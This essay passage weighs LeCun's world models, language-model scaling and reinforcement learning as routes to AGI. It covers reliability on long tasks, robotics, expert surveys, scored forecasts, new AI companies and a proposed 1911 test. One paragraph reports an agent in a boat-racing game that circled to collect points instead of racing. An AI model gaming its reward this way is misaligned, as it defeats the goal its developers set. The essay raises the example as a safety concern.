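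These figures can be put into LeCun's formula. If an agent has a constant chance e of making a fatal error in each minute's worth of work, its chance of finishing a task of n minutes is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 50% when n is about 0.69/e. Going from 50 minutes to ten hours therefore means e fell from about 1.4% to 0.12%. The formula describes how one model does worse on longer tasks, but nothing in it prevents the next model from having a smaller e. LeCun's claim that the problem needs a major redesign has not held up, since the labs made this progress with models that still generate text one token at a time.

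His case is stronger on reliability. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that METR's early results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure per minute. If that still holds, an agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person ten hours will complete 99% of tasks only when they take a person less than nine minutes. An engineer can accept a 50% success rate if a failed attempt does little harm and is easy to spot, but a company that wants an agent to handle its accounts unsupervised can't.

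The Riemann proof is an extreme example of a long task: it took about six weeks and contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. But Lean checks each step as it goes in, so no later result can depend on a false lemma, and Alpöge chose the direction. The proof shows that language models can sustain very long chains of correct work with an automatic checker and an expert guide. It is much weaker evidence about long plans without either.

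### Tasks without an answer key

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Transformer likewise reports that models still struggle in situations where no move is clearly right. Williams suggests that AI may be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics but have trouble planning a wedding.

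Planning a wedding shows why the gap exists. The planner has to find out what two people want when they may disagree or not know, deal with a florist who doesn't reply, and decide which relatives can sit together. Nobody learns how well the plan worked until the wedding day, and even then no program can score it. A lab therefore can't have a model practise planning weddings a million times, as it can with proofs.

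The gap is also hard to measure for the same reason. Tests with automatic scoring are easy to run, so researchers know much more precisely how good models are at mathematics than at judgement. Weak tests of open-ended work could account for part of the gap.

If the gap between tasks that can be rewarded automatically and open-ended ones is real and growing, it is slight evidence against both OpenAI's and DeepMind's bets. Believers in scaling expected better prediction to improve all abilities, and they can point out that open-ended skills are improving too, only more slowly. DeepMind's researchers expected trial and error to produce general intelligence, but so far its effects have been largest on tasks that labs can reward automatically. None of the mathematics results test Silver and Sutton's proposal to base rewards on real-world outcomes.

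### Cars and robots

LeCun's case is strongest for physical tasks. Chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug, as Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). Hebert says the task is much more complex than predicting the next word because it involves the geometry of the room, the motion of the hand and the contact between fingers and cup. But chatbots have no hands, so it is more useful to compare robots that use a language model with robots that don't.

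Self-driving cars are the most successful robots of this kind. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, carries paying passengers without a human driver, and its cars have travelled more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found in 2025 that over the first 56.7 million miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas.

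Waymo's cars needed far more practice than people do. In Transformer's survey, the writer recalls having to log 50 supervised hours to get a driving licence in Florida. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles, and Waymo's cars have driven more than 130,000 times as far. LeCun uses this kind of comparison to argue that current AI lacks something basic. A teenager also starts with sixteen years' experience of moving objects, which LeCun would say is what a world model should supply.

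Waymo uses both a language model and generated worlds to develop its self-driving cars. In late 2025 the company described a system with one part that processes sensor data quickly and another, trained with the help of Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle at the roadside. In February 2026 it announced a simulator, based on DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates rare events for training and testing.

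Robots for the home are much further behind. In 2025 Physical Intelligence tested its robot model π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. The robots cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in jobs lasting up to about 15 minutes, but they made mistakes. When 1X began taking orders for its home robot, NEO, that October, it planned to have staff control the robot remotely for chores it had not yet learned. Training data is still scarce, and start-ups pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry, according to Transformer.

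Most of the best-known robot systems, including π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics, start from a language model that can also process images. Gemini Robotics adds robot movements to the outputs Gemini can produce. The designers expect the robot to benefit from what the model has learned about objects and instructions, such as that a sponge is a good choice when someone asks for "something to wipe this up with".

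Developers use world models mostly during training. For GR00T N1, a 2025 model for humanoid robots, Nvidia took 88 hours of recordings of a robot operated by people and used video generators to produce about ten times as much footage from them. The control system combined a language model that could interpret images with a second network that produced the movements. So robotics companies are also combining the routes.

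This partly supports LeCun, since robotics companies have found a use for world models. But the systems described here generate pictures, which he considers a waste of effort, and none of them uses JEPA. They also keep language models, which he advised researchers to abandon. Language models may not be the reason for the slow progress in homes, since robots also lack the enormous supply of recorded experience that chatbots got from text. A robot built entirely around JEPA would need such data too, although LeCun hopes most of it could come from ordinary video.

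### What success in the market can't show

The rankings are a poor guide to which of the three theories is right, because companies that follow the same route get very different results. Llama 4 failed while OpenAI's language models did well, and Google's models later fell behind at writing code. Differences in engineering, management and data must explain much of this, and they could just as easily explain a difference in results between routes.

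The routes have also had unequal resources. No company has trained a JEPA with anything like the computing power behind the leading language models. Google designs its own AI chips and can offer Gemini in its search engine, and Meta can advertise Muse to billions of people. Because chatbots were selling, investors paid for more computing power, which made the chatbots better. A rival method might have worked as well with the same money, but none has been tested with it.

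Still, betting on a technical route partly means betting that the data and money it needs will be available. Language models came first partly because they had cheap text to learn from and could earn money long before they were generally intelligent. Their early success doesn't show whether the same route can also produce a robot that clears the table, or whether LeCun's route would have done so sooner with the same money.

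## Forecasts, surveys and new companies

Experiments and products haven't settled which route leads to AGI, but researchers still have to decide what to work on and investors have to decide what to fund. Surveys, predictions with specific dates and career moves are evidence of what these people believe, and some of the predictions are now old enough to check.

### The AAAI survey

The most quoted survey on scaling comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers. Between summer 2024 and spring 2025, a panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote a report on the future of the field, and the society surveyed its wider community on the same topics. It received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). About 20% of respondents were students, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North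 America.

In the AGI section, 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. TechSpot reported this as 76% of 475 researchers, but people could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those on public perceptions of AI and 31% those on robots and other AI with a body. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people who were interested enough in the topic to respond.

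The phrase "current AI approaches" is also ambiguous. TechSpot took it to mean adding computing power and data to current models. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, while the panel was working, and DeepSeek published its method in January 2025, two months before the report came out. Some respondents may have counted reinforcement learning on checkable problems as a current approach, while others may have been thinking only of pretraining. Someone who expected language models to reach AGI after one modest improvement could also have answered "unlikely".

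World models and reinforcement learning were also current approaches, so the result doesn't favour LeCun or DeepMind over OpenAI. Many respondents seem to have had a different route in mind. On the reasoning questions, 62% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning based on explicit logic and rules. In Sutton's history, such methods lost out. The respondents may have been partly right, since DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model with Lean, a symbolic program that checked the model's steps.

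The panel's own list of weaknesses included long-term planning, continuous learning and remembering specific past events, according to The Decoder. Planning has improved a lot since then, at least in software, where agents now finish jobs that take a person a day. Continuous learning has improved less, because developers still freeze a language model's parameters before releasing it.

Other large surveys mostly focus on when AI will reach a given level, so they provide little information about the route. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Together, they estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In the group's survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly polled several hundred experts, mainly on measurable outcomes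 such as test scores and sales.

### Scoring the advocates

Few predictions by advocates of the three bets have both a deadline and a clear outcome, which would make them more useful.

| Prediction | Made | Due | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun: a model trained on text will never learn that pushing a table moves the object on it | January 2022 | No date | Failed |
| LeCun: world models will replace language models | 2025 | 2028 to 2030 | Undecided |
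| Alexandre LeBrun, AMI Labs: companies will adopt the label "world model" to raise money | March 2026 | September 2026 | Largely fulfilled |
| Altman: OpenAI will have an AI research assistant as good as an intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Probably fulfilled |
| Sutskever: progress will again depend on research, after five years of scaling | November 2025 | No date | Partly fulfilled |
| Legg: even odds of human-level AI | 2011 | 2028 | Undecided |
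| Hassabis: even odds that AGI needs one or two more big ideas | 2026 | No date | Undecided |

LeCun made the failed prediction on Lex Fridman's podcast. He said that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within a year, ChatGPT could answer the question. Later models may have learned the answer from his interview, but that can't explain how well text-trained models do on thousands of other everyday physical problems. DeepMind's Gopher had already answered about four in five of those problems correctly before the interview. LeCun's prediction was about what such a model would know, and he may still be right that it couldn't control an arm well enough to push the table without spilling a drink.

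The deadline for LeCun's forecast that world models would displace language models within three to five years is 2028 at the earliest. In a version from Davos in January 2025, he said that within five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central component of an AI system. There is little sign of this so far. The leading assistants are language models, and so are large parts of the best-known robot systems. If a successful system uses a language model to reason and a world model to plan its movements, people could also disagree about whether language models have been displaced. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026.

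According to Transformer, LeBrun, the chief executive of LeCun's new company, told TechCrunch that "world models" would be the next buzzword and that in six months every company would use the term to raise funding. "Every company" was an exaggeration, but three months later LeCun complained in a podcast quoted by ABC News that the term was "quickly becoming a buzzword".

Altman's goal of an intern-level assistant for AI research is vague. The model behind OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers did work far beyond the ability of most interns, though in a different subject.

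Sutskever's remark about returning to an "age of research" is harder to judge. He doubted that making models 100 times larger would transform them. The prediction error of OpenAI's models began to fall quickly again in 2026, so pretraining doesn't seem to have ended. But much of the improvement probably came from better data and methods, which took research with the "big computers" he mentioned. In the same interview he guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, a period that doesn't end until 2045.

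Legg based his date mainly on the growth of computing power and data. If AGI arrives by 2028, that will be stronger evidence for his belief in scale than for DeepMind's early preference for games.

In a podcast interview that Transformer quoted, Hassabis put the odds that AGI still requires another major idea or two at about even. That estimate is hard to prove wrong. Forecasters often score a probability by squaring its difference from the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. But the estimate still reflects a change in thinking at DeepMind, whose founders once confidently called the importance of language a mistaken hypothesis. Hassabis now thinks existing techniques, which start with a language model, might reach AGI "with some innovation".

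### Forecasts that were too low

The writer Benjamin Todd scored a much larger set of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), which covers the previous 18 months. Members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders, whom many people suspect of hype, were only slightly too optimistic.

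The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but predicted a top score of only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Models reached 94% by September.

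Forecasters had done better over a shorter period. Epoch AI compared a survey's median predictions for 2025 with the results at the end of that year. The median prediction for the best FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. The predictions were too low for a test of computer use (60% against an actual 72.6%) and a test of cybersecurity skills (62% against 82%). The largest of these errors was 20 points, compared with Todd's 62-point miss on FrontierMath.

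This record is a reason to discount confident claims that progress is about to stop, including some from experts. It is less directly relevant to the AAAI result, because AI can beat every forecast on mathematics and revenue and still fall short of AGI. The tests also favour problems with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best, and nobody has a comparable record of forecasts for tasks such as planning a wedding or clearing a table.

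### Researchers who left

Changing jobs takes more commitment than answering a survey, so it is better evidence of sincere belief. Louis Castricato was in his eighth year of studying language models when he left Brown University to found Overworld, a world-model company. "We basically have passed the point of doing real fundamental LLM research," he told the Associated Press. He complained that only applications remained. A researcher might find that work boring even if he expected the applications to change the world.

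David Silver, who had led research on reinforcement learning at DeepMind since 2013, gave a similar reason for leaving. Transformer quotes him as saying that "Other forms of AI will succeed in my absence". He evidently thought he would make more difference on a neglected route than on a crowded one. That choice is sensible even for someone who thinks the crowded route is more likely to work.

Researchers have also moved towards language models. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, joined Anthropic. Tim Brooks worked on OpenAI's Sora, then led DeepMind's work on simulated worlds before Meta hired him to build models that generate several kinds of media. But reporters rarely write about the thousands of researchers who stayed where they were.

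### AMI Labs

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, where he is executive chairman, is the most direct test of his bet. He left Meta partly over its commitment to language models, and within a month he was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $3.5 billion (Smith, 2025). Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that the Paris company raised $1.03 billion in March, when it was less than three months old. The investors included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office.

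AMI Labs had no plans to earn revenue when it raised the money, according to Transformer. In September Michael Rabbat, its vice president of world models, told a conference that the company was in a "research and building phase" and wouldn't discuss products. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, says AMI Labs had explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships.

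Begeek's *World models* (2026) describes the secrecy as a strategy to stop competitors from copying or overtaking these companies, and reports that even some partners and suppliers don't know exactly what the companies are working on. But a company that hadn't yet found a use for its technology would be secretive too, so the best public evidence on LeCun's approach is still the JEPA research, including the proof he co-wrote in May and the tests showing that current models are brittle.

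### Ineffable Intelligence and Safe Superintelligence

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. It aims to build systems that learn from experience and play without imitating any human data. This is the strong form of DeepMind's bet, which AlphaZero's results support only for games. The company had no product when Transformer surveyed the field, and Transformer did not expect it to have one for quite some time.

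Silver's route also has a safety problem that language models partly avoid. In OpenAI's early days, its researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in circles collecting points instead of racing. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who runs the non-profit Convergent Research, told Transformer that a model trained on human writing picks up something close to ordinary human values, which developers can adjust. A system that has learned only from rewards has no such starting point, so any flaw in the rewards matters more.

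Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that the company would have one product, a safe superintelligence, and would sell nothing until it was finished. It raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. Gross left for Meta a few months later.

Sutskever has said that the company is trying to understand why people generalise from experience so much better than current models do, but he has published no method. Investors still valued it at several times as much as AMI Labs, whose approach LeCun has described in his papers. They were mainly betting on Sutskever, who had recognised the importance of scale before most of his colleagues.

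### World Labs

World Labs got further towards becoming a business. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded it in 2024. She had created ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that helped researchers show what deep learning could do. In February 2026 the company raised $1 billion from investors including the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD (World Labs, 2026). By then it had released Marble, which turns text, pictures or video into a three-dimensional scene.

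On 28 September AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares. World Labs (2026) expects the sale to close by the end of the year if regulators approve. Li will become AMD's chief scientist. She wrote that World Labs had started from the belief that "language alone isn't sufficient", a view she shares with LeCun. According to Oreskovic (2026), the purchase should help AMD design chips for robots and self-driving cars and compete with Nvidia. AMD had already invested in World Labs twice and, according to AMD's *Investing in World Labs*, worked with the company on "technical and go-to-market collaborations".

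The sale is weak evidence for LeCun's design. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes the company's newest model as a transformer that takes in text, images, video and 3D data and generates what comes next, including up to a minute of video. World Labs says Atlas improves with more computing power and expects this to continue. Atlas is much closer to OpenAI's approach, applied to a different kind of data, than to JEPA, which avoids generating pictures.

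Transformer quotes World Labs as saying that cities generated by Genie 3 and by one of World Labs' own earlier models "may look flawless from above" but fall apart when someone tries to drive through them.

### What a billion dollars buys

An investor can sensibly back a company that will probably fail, because the most they can lose is their stake and the possible gain is many times larger. These investments therefore don't necessarily show that well-informed people expect the companies to succeed.

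AMI Labs shows how low the odds can be. Its valuation of $3.5 billion didn't include the new money, so the company was worth $4.53 billion afterwards and the new investors owned about 23% of it. Suppose the company will be worth V if its route succeeds and nothing if it fails. Investors break even on average if the probability of success, p, satisfies

p × V = $4.53 billion

If success would make AMI Labs worth $500 billion, the required probability of success, p, is 0.9%. Real investors need a higher probability because later fundraising will shrink their share and they want a return for waiting. If their share halves and they want 25% a year for ten years, p rises to about 17%. The $500 billion figure is invented, and a larger one would lower the required probability. Even at 17%, an investor could put money into AMI Labs while thinking that LeCun is probably wrong.

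Investors can also make money without AGI. World Labs had a reported valuation of $5 billion in February, and seven months later AMD agreed to pay $8.2 billion for it. The February investors gained roughly 64% on paper if the $5 billion included the new money, or 37% if it didn't, though nobody had shown that world models lead to general intelligence. Nvidia invested in both AMI Labs and World Labs, partly to support its customers, and language models run on its chips as well.

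Scaling has far more money behind it. The four new companies raised about $6 billion between them, around a twelfth of what Meta alone promised to invest in AI in 2025. But investors may back language models without expecting them to reach AGI, because chatbots and coding agents already bring in tens of billions of dollars a year. The new money matters because two of the four companies can now afford to try LeCun's design and Silver's idea of learning without human data. No company had spent heavily on training a system either way before.

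### A test from 1911

Hassabis's proposed 1911 test would check whether an AI system can invent a new theory, an ability that many critics think language models lack. The system would have to come up with general relativity, Einstein's account of gravity, which he completed in November 1915.

The date is well chosen because most of the ideas and evidence behind general relativity already existed. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and realised in 1907 that a falling person doesn't feel their own weight. Mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allows. In 1911 Einstein calculated how much the Sun should bend starlight and got about half the correct value. He still had to connect gravity with the curvature of space and time, which took him four more years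 and help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann.

Running the test properly would be difficult. A single modern footnote in a scanned book could reveal the answer, and so could a developer's hint that the system should study curved spaces. The system would also have to choose one theory itself, because a physicist who knows general relativity could pick it out of a million failed attempts. It could check its candidates against Mercury's orbit, since a correct theory gives the missing 43 arcseconds without any adjustment.

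Old text is also much scarcer. In 2025 a team in Zurich trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on 80 billion tokens written before 1914. That is about the right amount of text for a model of that size by the Chinchilla recipe, but training GPT-3 took more than 150 times as much computation. A system limited to surviving text from before 1911 might fail simply because it had too little to learn from.

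What a pass would mean depends on how the developers built the system:

- **A model trained only to predict text.** This would be remarkable support for OpenAI's original bet. It would also refute Silver and Sutton's claim that imitation can't take a system beyond the knowledge of its time.
- **A language model with reinforcement learning.** This would support combining the two routes, as the leading labs now do. To find out how much DeepMind's part contributed, the developers would have to give the same test to the model before reinforcement learning. It wouldn't support the idea of learning without human data, because the system would have started from human books.
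- **A system that plans with a separate world model.** LeCun could fairly claim this as a success, particularly if the system failed without that part. Einstein's falling person is a good example of reasoning by imagining a physical situation. But a pass by an ordinary language model would leave LeCun's argument about robots untouched, since a machine could discover general relativity and still be unable to pick up a cup.

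We would learn less from a failure, because thousands of physicists had the same books in 1911 and nearly all would have failed the test too.
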